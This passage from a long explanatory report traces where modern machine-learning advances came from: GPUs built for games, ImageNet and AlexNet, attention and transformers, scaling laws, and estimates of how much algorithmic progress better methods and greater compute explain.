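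Researchers neglected neural networks for empirical as well as theoretical reasons. The support vector machine was more accurate than the specially designed network on the postcode digits, so preferring it was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

The reply defends the methods of statistics better than its record of prediction. A forecaster in 2001 could not have used existing theory to predict how well a network with billions of weights would perform. Breiman admitted that no theory explained even why boosting, a popular way of combining classifiers, worked so well on realistic amounts of data. But statisticians had also promoted testing a method on examples not used to train it, which was a more reliable guide than theory, and machine learning researchers later got their evidence that large networks worked from such tests.

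## How much depended on hardware and data built for other purposes?

Large networks needed more computing power and data than machine learning researchers had in 2001. Much of both came from outside the field. Engineers had developed graphics processors for video games, and most of the training photographs and text came from people who had put them on the web for their own reasons.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

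A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colour of every pixel on a screen. Ian Buck, who was researching computer graphics at Stanford in 2000, told The Next Platform that the programs for colouring a pixel at that time had perhaps four or eight instructions, but ran on a million pixels sixty times a second. The chip can work on many pixels at once because calculating one pixel's colour doesn't require the result for another.

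The calculations in a neural network have the same form, since the units in a layer can all add up their weighted inputs without waiting for one another. Suppose a layer has two units, and a program runs two tiny images through it together:

| | Image A, pixels (2, 1) | Image B, pixels (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, weights (1, 2) | 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 |
| Unit 2, weights (3, −1) | 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0 |

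A GPU can compute all four sums at the same time. The whole table is a matrix multiplication. For a batch of 100 images, a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each requires 100,000 such sums, which together involve 100 million multiplications. Backpropagation also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU speeds up training as well.

A conventional processor, or CPU, must handle programs in which each step may depend on the last, so it devotes many of its transistors to control circuits and to caches, which keep data close at hand. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explain that a GPU uses far more of its transistors for arithmetic. Their Nvidia GTX 280 had 240 simple cores, while the CPU in the same computer had two complex ones. But a GPU is fast only if the program suits it. When Raina and colleagues multiplied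 two large matrices, moving data to and from the card took most of the time. They reduced the transfer time by keeping all the weights on the card and sending the training examples in large chunks.

### From games to CUDA

Before 2007, programmers had to express their calculations as drawing operations to run them on a graphics card. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) stored a network's inputs and weights as two textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects, and had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. The card computed the "colour" of each pixel by multiplying a row of one texture by a column of the other, so the finished picture was the product of the two matrices.

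Oh and Jung's network looked for text in images by classifying each pixel as text or non-text, based on the 11 × 11 square around it. An ATI Radeon 9700 Pro graphics card ran the network about 20 times as fast as a CPU did, even though nearly nine-tenths of the card's time went to creating textures. But they sped up only the network's use, not its training.

Buck's group at Stanford had used a similar trick and later developed Brook, a system that let programmers use graphics cards without writing graphics commands. In 2004 Buck took this work to Nvidia, which makes graphics cards, and it led to CUDA. With CUDA, a programmer writes an ordinary function in C, a widely used language, and the card runs thousands of copies of it on different pieces of data. Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it in 2007.

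Nvidia developed CUDA as a tool for general scientific computing, not for neural networks, and it ran on hardware built for games. Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008), in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, attributed the GPU's evolution to the "insatiable market demand" for 3D graphics. The early CUDA applications they listed included chemistry, physics and sorting, but no neural networks. According to The Next Platform, the first users also included oil and gas companies and defence researchers. The large games market made the cards cheap and common. Nvidia reported selling more than 350 million CUDA-capable GPUs in five years (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's CUDA is Already 5 Years Old*, 2011), and few of the buyers can have wanted them for machine learning.

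Raina and colleagues used CUDA to train stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, the method that Hinton's group had made popular in 2006. The published examples they found had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million. Their GPU was up to 70 times as fast as a two-core CPU, which cut the training time for a network of that size from several weeks to about a day. The speed-up was only about tenfold for a design that used many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

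Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, went back to plain backpropagation, which had seemed to work badly in networks with many layers. They suspected that such networks just needed more training. Their largest network had 12 million weights and took almost five days to train on a GTX 280 graphics card. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as a CPU, so training would have taken about half a year without it.

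The network misread 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits. The best earlier method, which prepared the network one layer at a time before the final training, had misread 39. The difference is tiny, but it showed that an old, simple method could match much more complicated ones if it ran for long enough. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

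The same group then turned to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three standard image tests. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported a network that outperformed people by a factor of two at recognising traffic signs.

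### AlexNet

Later in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. The training set had 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and was marked wrong only if none matched the label. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

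AlexNet has about 60 million weights. Five convolutional layers detect features, and three more layers, whose units each connect to every unit in the previous layer, combine them into a probability for each category. The network was too big for one graphics card's memory, so Krizhevsky split it between two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer cards made for gamers. The two halves exchanged signals only at certain layers because communication between the cards was slow. Training took five to six days. The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, while a single network had an error rate of 18.2%.

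Very little of the method was new:

| Part of AlexNet | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Changing the weights after each small batch of examples | Robbins and Monro's rule, 1951 |
| Convolutional layers with backpropagation | LeCun's postcode reader, 1989 |
| Altered copies of the training images | Digit recognition, by 2003 |
| Convolutional networks on GPUs | Document processing, 2006 |
| Units that output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise | Restricted Boltzmann machines, 2010 |
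| Dropout, which silences half of a layer's units at random for each example | Hinton's own group, earlier in 2012 |

The last two parts were recent inventions from within machine learning. The units in the fifth row have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, so the backward signal fades less than with units whose response levels off. In one of Krizhevsky's tests, a small network learned six times as fast with these units. Dropout reduced the network's tendency to memorise its training images. But the most obvious difference from earlier networks was scale, and the Toronto group expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

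### Where the data came from

AlexNet's photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that computer scientists at Princeton had begun to publish three years earlier. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, aimed to collect hundreds of photographs for each of tens of thousands of concepts. They took the list of concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each group to broader and narrower ones. For instance, it links "husky" to "working dog", then to "dog" and "canine".

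WordNet came from psycholinguistics, the study of how the mind handles language. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) wrote in *Introduction to WordNet* that theories of how people store words in memory had inspired its design. George Miller worked in Princeton's psychology department but was also interested in computing. His 1985 paper *Dictionaries of the Mind* discussed what psychological research on words implied for computers that process language. Even so, WordNet's creators were organising words rather than photographs.

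Deng and colleagues found the photographs by entering the words for each concept into several image search engines, in five languages, and collected more than 10,000 candidates per concept on average. Only about a tenth of search results showed the right concept, so the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check the candidates. Workers saw a definition and a set of images, and marked those that showed the object.

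Several workers checked each image, because some made mistakes and some concepts were hard to judge. If the first two workers both said yes, the label had a 97% chance of being right for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat", so harder concepts needed more votes. In a sample of 80 concepts, 99.7% of the accepted images were correct. The first version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images of 5,247 concepts. By August 2014 it had 14.2 million images of 21,841 concepts, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

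The borrowed categories also caused problems. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), workers only had to confirm one proposed label and never saw similar alternatives, so a worker could easily accept a photograph of one dog breed as another without knowing that each had its own label.

ImageNet combined ingredients that came from psychologists, people sharing photographs online, and a general market for casual work. Those ingredients count as enabling technologies in this report's sense, but ImageNet doesn't, because Deng and colleagues built it for research on image recognition. The idea of combining the ingredients on this scale came from computer vision.

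Language models depend even more on data made for other purposes. People wrote web pages to inform, sell or argue, and hardly any expected their writing to be used to train a machine. Developers did not have to pay anyone to label this text, because the models learn by predicting the next word, which is already in the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, mostly from the web. That was some 3,000 times as much text as IBM's speech group got from its antitrust documents. No laboratory could have commissioned that much text, since a person writing 1,000 words a day would need more than half a million years to produce it. Developers do commission the preference comparisons they use to refine chatbots, but those collections are much smaller.

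### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks as promising until decades later.

Hooker blames much of the delay on CPUs, which handle large matrix multiplications badly because data has to pass between the processor and its memory through a narrow channel. CPUs also improved so quickly and predictably that companies had little reason to develop anything else. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also better suited to programs that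 reason with logical rules than to neural networks.

The GPU experiments fit this account well. The GPUs of the mid-2000s also helped neural networks more than their main rivals, support vector machines and decision trees, which need more access to memory. But GPUs were not essential. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 CPU cores in three days. Hooker notes that a year later researchers did the same task with a few GPUs. An organisation with Google's resources could probably have developed deep learning on CPUs, but more slowly and at a much greater cost, which a university group could not have afforded.

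The theory explains the earlier history of backpropagation less well, since computers of the late 1960s could have run the family-tree network of 1986.

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing its least important weights, which leaves irregular gaps in the matrices. GPUs gain little speed from these gaps, but Hooker describes pruning as a very successful way to compress networks. Chip designers then began adding support for it. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), researchers can encourage such changes by writing algorithms for new hardware early, which helps create a market for that hardware.

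Pruning had an advantage, though, because it works on networks that companies already use, whereas an unfamiliar architecture has no existing customers. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better track how the parts of an object fit together, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs, and they never became popular. Hardware seems to have held them back, but they might also have failed on ideal hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to assess. There is good evidence that hardware affects when an idea succeeds, but much less that it has permanently kept better ideas from succeeding.

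### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use computation, such as search and learning, are ultimately the most effective by a large margin. These methods do not depend on human knowledge of a particular task. The argument rests on the falling cost of computation. If the amount available were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the general method overtakes the specialised one.

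Chess is one of the clearest examples in *The Bitter Lesson*. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through an enormous number of possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and the result dismayed them. Deep Blue also used some human knowledge, since chess masters helped tune how it scored positions, but the scale of its search set it apart.

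The digit network that Cireşan and colleagues built in 2010 relied on human knowledge as well as computation, with that knowledge now built into the training data instead of the architecture. They used what they knew about handwriting to create extra training images. They distorted the digits to imitate small, uncontrolled movements of the hand muscles, and rotated 1s and 7s less than the others because the two are easy to confuse.

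Convolutional networks fit Sutton's argument less well. Their weight sharing builds in the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. These networks led image recognition from AlexNet's win in 2012 until the end of the decade. In 2020 Google researchers tested a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images and found that it was less accurate than convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The transformer could do better, but only after training on much larger collections, the largest with about 300 million images.

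This arguably confirms the bitter lesson, though late. Because the lesson may take most of a decade to hold true, it is little help in predicting which method will lead next year. It is more useful as a warning against assuming that today's best specialised method will stay ahead.

Hooker's argument also suggests that the methods that benefit most are the ones that can use whatever kind of computation is becoming cheap. This refines the bitter lesson, which treats computation as a single resource that keeps getting cheaper. GPUs mainly made matrix multiplication cheaper, and capsule networks, though they also learn from data, could not take full advantage of that.

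### Chips for models and models for chips

By 2026 AI no longer depended on hardware built for games. Google had been using its own neural network chips for about a decade, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had included dedicated circuits for multiplying small matrices since 2017. Someone forecasting AI in 2004 had little reason to follow graphics cards, but chip companies now announce AI processors well before they sell them.

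Developers also design models to suit the chips. The inventors of Mamba arranged its calculations so that the running state stays in the GPU's fastest memory. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used eight-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic in training its V3 model. Its Nvidia chips could multiply these faster than the usual sixteen-bit numbers.

This cooperation makes popular architectures cheaper to run, but it could make new ones harder to try. In 2020 Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and noted that the chip must stay in use for more than three years to be worthwhile. Chip makers therefore prefer to design for networks that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that transformers could in this way crowd out alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

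So far the lock-in is only partial, since Nvidia's own Nemotron models combine attention and state-space layers. But the newer state-space layers are faster partly because they were redesigned to do most of their work as matrix multiplications, so they are a fairly small departure from what the chips already do well.

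## Which advances came from inside the field, and how much progress do they explain?

The transformer and most of the other changes behind modern language models came from people trying to make neural networks work better, not from theories borrowed from other fields. Estimates of how much training compute several of these changes saved suggest that two internal advances account for most of the gain from better language-model methods since 2012, although growth in training compute contributed more than better methods did.

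### Signals that fade

A recurrent network, like a state-space model, carries a running summary forward as it reads a text. During training, the error signal that travels back through the text can fade just as an early word's effect on the summary does, because each step multiplies it by a slope that is often below 1. Sepp Hochreiter identified this problem in a student thesis in Munich in 1991. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the long short-term memory, or LSTM. Each of its memory cells follows the rule

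c_t = c_(t−1) + i_t g_t

where c_t is the cell's content at step t and g_t is the new material. The input gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for itself, decides how much of the new material gets in. Because the old content carries over unchanged, the slope from one step to the next is exactly 1, and the error signal can travel back a long way. Schmidhuber's group later added a gate that lets the cell forget.

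Networks with many layers had a similar problem. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research found that a plain image network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its own training images. They added residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

Here F is whatever the block's layers compute. If F has a slope of 0.1, the slope across the block is 1.1. After ten blocks the backward signal is 2.6 times its original size, but without the added x it would be a ten-billionth of that original size. He's team trained a network with 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.6%, against AlexNet's 15.3%. Earlier in 2015, Schmidhuber's group had tackled the same problem with gates modelled on the LSTM's. Both remedies came from people who had run into the problem in neural networks and knew the earlier attempts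 to solve it.

### Attention, with a three-word example

By 2014 several groups were translating with pairs of recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. A 50-word sentence therefore had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length was why such systems did badly on long sentences. They kept a separate list of numbers for each word of the original sentence and let the decoder select from these lists each time it wrote a word.

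Suppose the decoder is translating "the green car" into French. It has written "la" and next needs "voiture" (car). To keep the arithmetic short, we give each English word only two numbers, one for colour and one for vehicles.

| English word | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Word's numbers | Weight × numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| green | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (1, 0) | (0.114, 0) |
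| car | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.844) |
| Total | | 23.81 | 1.000 | | (0.114, 0.844) |

First, a small network scores each English word by comparing it with the decoder's current state. The program then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies each word's numbers by its weight and adds up the results. The decoder receives (0.114, 0.844), which is mostly "car". For the next French word, "verte", the scores of "green" and "car" might swap, and the decoder would receive mostly "green".

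The weights are useful partly because they can be spread over several words. The choice between "la" and "le" depends on the gender of the noun, so the decoder has to use "car" as well as "the". The weights also change smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the scoring network together with the rest of the model.

Bahdanau and his co-authors trained translation networks with and without attention on the same English and French texts. Attention raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. A conventional system scored 33.3, but much of its lead came from rare words outside the networks' vocabulary of 30,000. On sentences without such words, a network with attention that had trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the conventional system. Translations from the network without attention got much worse as sentences grew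 longer, while the best network with attention showed no such decline, even at 50 words or more.

This history is relevant to the dispute over whether attention came from neuroscience. Bahdanau and colleagues presented their method as a way to avoid squeezing a whole sentence into a fixed-length vector, and used the word "attention" to describe how the finished mechanism behaves. The idea of aligning words in two languages was familiar from statistical translation, which IBM's speech researchers had helped to start. Information theory is therefore a more plausible distant source of attention than neuroscience.

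### The transformer

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the recurrent network and kept the attention mechanism. In their transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score one word's relevance to another, the program multiplies the first word's key by the second word's query, number by number, and adds up the products. It scales the scores, converts them into weights as in the table, and averages the values using those weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, and residual connections add each step's input to its output.

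A recurrent network has to process words one at a time, while a transformer can process all the words of a text at once during training, which suits graphics processors. The transformer combined attention from translation research with residual connections from image recognition, both less than three years old when it was introduced.

### Scaling laws

Researchers then had to decide how large a transformer should be and how much text to train it on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average penalty for its predictions, its loss, falls along smooth curves as the model, the data and the training compute grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

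L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of words and pieces of words in the training data. E is a floor that no model can get below. The two fractions are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a bigger model has to train on less text.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the formula gives the following results for two DeepMind models that took roughly the same training compute:

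| Model | Weights | Training data | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but has a lower loss, because Gopher was trained on far too little text for its size. Kaplan's results had encouraged this imbalance by implying that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing model size and data about equally.

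Kaplan's team had extrapolated from small models and left some of the weights out of the count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until models became very large, and because finding it took many expensive training runs.

### Learning to reason

The most recent advance in this line changed how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, were trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Both models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

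In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt's reward depends on how it compares with the others. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. The right attempts count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25, before a final rescaling. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. An early version of R1, trained only this way, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a mathematics competition for American school students.

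If all eight attempts fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the method works poorly, or not at all, in models below a certain size. By 2024 the method's parts were old, and reinforcement learning had long been a branch of machine learning.

### How the field chose among its ideas

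Attention and residual connections both won acceptance through their scores on public benchmarks. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and computational analysis to trace how AI came to rely on such benchmarks. Until the late 1980s, it says, AI researchers judged one another's work much as other basic scientists do, through peer review and agreement on theory. The field split into competing camps, results fell short of promises, and funders withdrew. The US government then pushed the field towards tasks of military and commercial interest, and towards measuring progress by predictive accuracy on shared datasets.

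Most of the winning ideas came from inside the field, but the practice of using benchmarks to choose among them came largely from a funder. Benchmarks let researchers who disagree about theory agree on which program is better, and they give newcomers a quick way to prove themselves, wherever their ideas come from. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking with much of AI's rapid progress, and they note that the field advanced most dramatically after it let outsiders set its agenda.

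They also argue that benchmarks discourage exploration, and that deep learning took over because it benefited most from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. Attention is a partial counterexample, since it raised the translation score by half with the same training data. Determining how far the general claim holds requires separating the effects of better methods and more computing.

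### Measuring better methods

The usual measure of an advance is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. For example, Hoffmann's formula implies that a model with the best balance of size and data could match Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 4.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the combined gain from all improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. (Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, is not the Ho who worked on diffusion.) They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which the same model size and data count for more each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance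 halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues' estimates, extended from 2014 to 2023, imply a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. Later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues called it a naive extrapolation and noted that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Over the same nine years, training compute grew about a million-fold. Because the two factors multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is by logarithms: ln(1,000,000) / ln(22,000 × 1,000,000) = 0.58, so more compute accounts for 58% of the progress and better methods for 42%. A second calculation, based on pairs of actual models, put compute's share between 60% and 95%.

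### Taking the gain apart

A total like this does not show which changes mattered. Gundlach and colleagues tested some of the changes by removing or replacing one part of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | What it does | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each step instead of after | Keeps signals at a standard size | 1.87 |
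| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Gives each weight its own step size | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Changes how units respond to their input | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how the step size shrinks during training | Under 1.05 |

None of the changes improved efficiency by a factor of 2, and their gains overlapped. When the team reversed four of them together, leaving the optimiser unchanged, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, the total gain at this small scale was only a factor of 7.9.

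They found the missing progress when they trained models of different sizes. The part of the loss above the floor scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute cuts this part of the loss by 19% for the transformer. The LSTM needs about 24 times the compute for the same reduction (10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24), so the transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

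This changes what Ho's estimate means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes an imaginary field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, a method that tracks efficiency by date will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over that period, even though the algorithms did not change.

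Extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach's curves give a total gain of about 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The first two changes together account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 0.88, or 88%, of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The value of both depends on the amount of compute, so developers using little compute gained much less. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the total improvement might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected over ten years under Moore's law.

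Small tests can therefore make a very valuable idea look ordinary, which is a weakness of choosing methods by benchmark. A laboratory that could afford only the smallest of these experiments would have seen the transformer as a useful improvement, not one worth a factor of hundreds.

### How firm are these figures?

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the analysis. Gundlach's models had at most 29 million weights, and the team projected the results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360. The two big changes still account for most of the total across that range, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the estimated sizes of their gains. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned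 LSTM might narrow the gap.

The result also depends on the reference model. Mixture-of-experts transformers activate only a few parts of the network for each word. The efficiency of a series of these models, growing in size, improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but in Gundlach's analysis it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Forethought cites two later studies in which the design's advantage grows with compute, reaching 7 times in one and 20 times in the other. The "everything else" row may therefore be too small.

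*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains a different weakness in Ho's method. Laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods tend to use less data, a statistical model will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much progress to the passage of time. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho's fit. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that Ho's method could overstate the rate of progress ninefold, in which case the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

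That figure is uncertain because the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and Anson Ho's team attributed the gap to the size of the models in its dataset. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias. Even so, Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

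Gundlach's experiments avoid this bias because the same team chose both the methods and the compute. Their total is about a sixth of Ho's. This apparent rough agreement between two very different approaches is weak evidence, because most plausible answers would have agreed with a range as wide as 485 to 35,860.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer work suggests that better training data accounts for a large part of the progress that earlier studies credited to algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12, and better designs gave a gain of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a trained classifier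 to select useful text.

Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in Gundlach's table. It may also overstate the value of filtering, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text that would make a small one perform worse. Patel and Han argue that newer designs mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a test on small models can't detect.

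Training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026, a roughly 600-fold drop. By the LessWrong essay's guess, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient code 2.5 and better data 8. Its author claims no expertise in training language models, and many other splits would give the same total, but the example shows how easily people can credit algorithms with gains that came from elsewhere.

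Compute still explains most of the performance of the most capable models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of the performance of leading models to compute. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold. Methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Part of that fall came from company-specific advantages, which can include secret methods, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The analysis by Mertens and colleagues, like Ho's, relies on models that companies chose to build,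 so Whitfill's criticism applies to it too.

None of these studies properly covers training after pretraining. Anson Ho includes it in Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, although those models also use more compute to answer each question. Ho also thinks that much of the overall gain comes from data, including text generated by larger models to train smaller ones. Training on such text makes the small model look very efficient because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

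Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the 2024 estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still pools the 8.4-month halving time with three other figures, including one of nine months for image recognition.

### Where the largest gains came from

The table sorts the main gains by where the idea came from, using the disciplines as they stood when the work appeared. The figures come from different tests and amounts of compute, so they are rough, and multiplying them together would not be valid.

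| Advance | Estimated gain | Idea origin | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 at 2023 compute | Inside | Chips first built for graphics |
| Better training data, 2019–2025 | 12 in small models | Inside | Text that people wrote for other purposes |
| Training to reason | About 10 on some tests | Inside | Older roots in psychology and control theory |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 at 2023 compute | Inside | Physicists helped discover the first scaling laws |
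| Mixture of experts | 2, possibly much more | Inside | Little |

By this coding, every large measured gain in language-model methods since 2012 came from inside the field. Tracing each idea further back would place more of them outside, but it would be odd to call reinforcement learning an import in 2024. The clearest outside contribution is the million-fold growth in training compute, which is not counted as a method. That growth began on hardware designed for games, and in Ho's accounting it contributed more than all the methods.

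However, the table covers only language models, so it omits diffusion, the strongest case for physics. It is also biased towards recent work because it starts from an LSTM, which already learned by backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent and predicted the next word. Those older ideas came mostly from control theory, statistics and information theory, and the table gives them no credit because both sides of every comparison use them. A better starting point would not fix this because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, the compute-equivalent gain can be undefined when the older method stops improving. IBM's word-counting model of the 1980s used only the previous two words, so no amount of compute would have made it match a modern language model. The gain from replacing it with a trained network therefore has no finite value.

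## What do citation records show about ideas entering machine learning?

Comparisons of training compute don't measure the contribution of ideas that both methods already use. Citations offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers list the work they drew on, and databases now hold billions of these references. If AI researchers have taken many ideas from other disciplines, their papers should cite some work from those disciplines.

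A citation flow is the share of one field's references that go to another field. If a field's papers contain 1,000 references and 50 are to psychology papers, the field's flow to psychology is 5%. Any ideas move in the opposite direction, from psychology into the field.

To calculate a flow, researchers have to assign every paper to a field. There are too many papers to sort by hand, so they usually use a program. The database Semantic Scholar, for example, uses one that chooses from 23 broad fields based on each paper's title and abstract, and is right 86% of the time. Errors at that rate matter most for small fields. Suppose 80 of 100 references are to computer science and two are to psychology. If the program mislabels only three of the 80 as psychology, psychology's share rises from 2% to 5%.

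### From philosophy to mathematics

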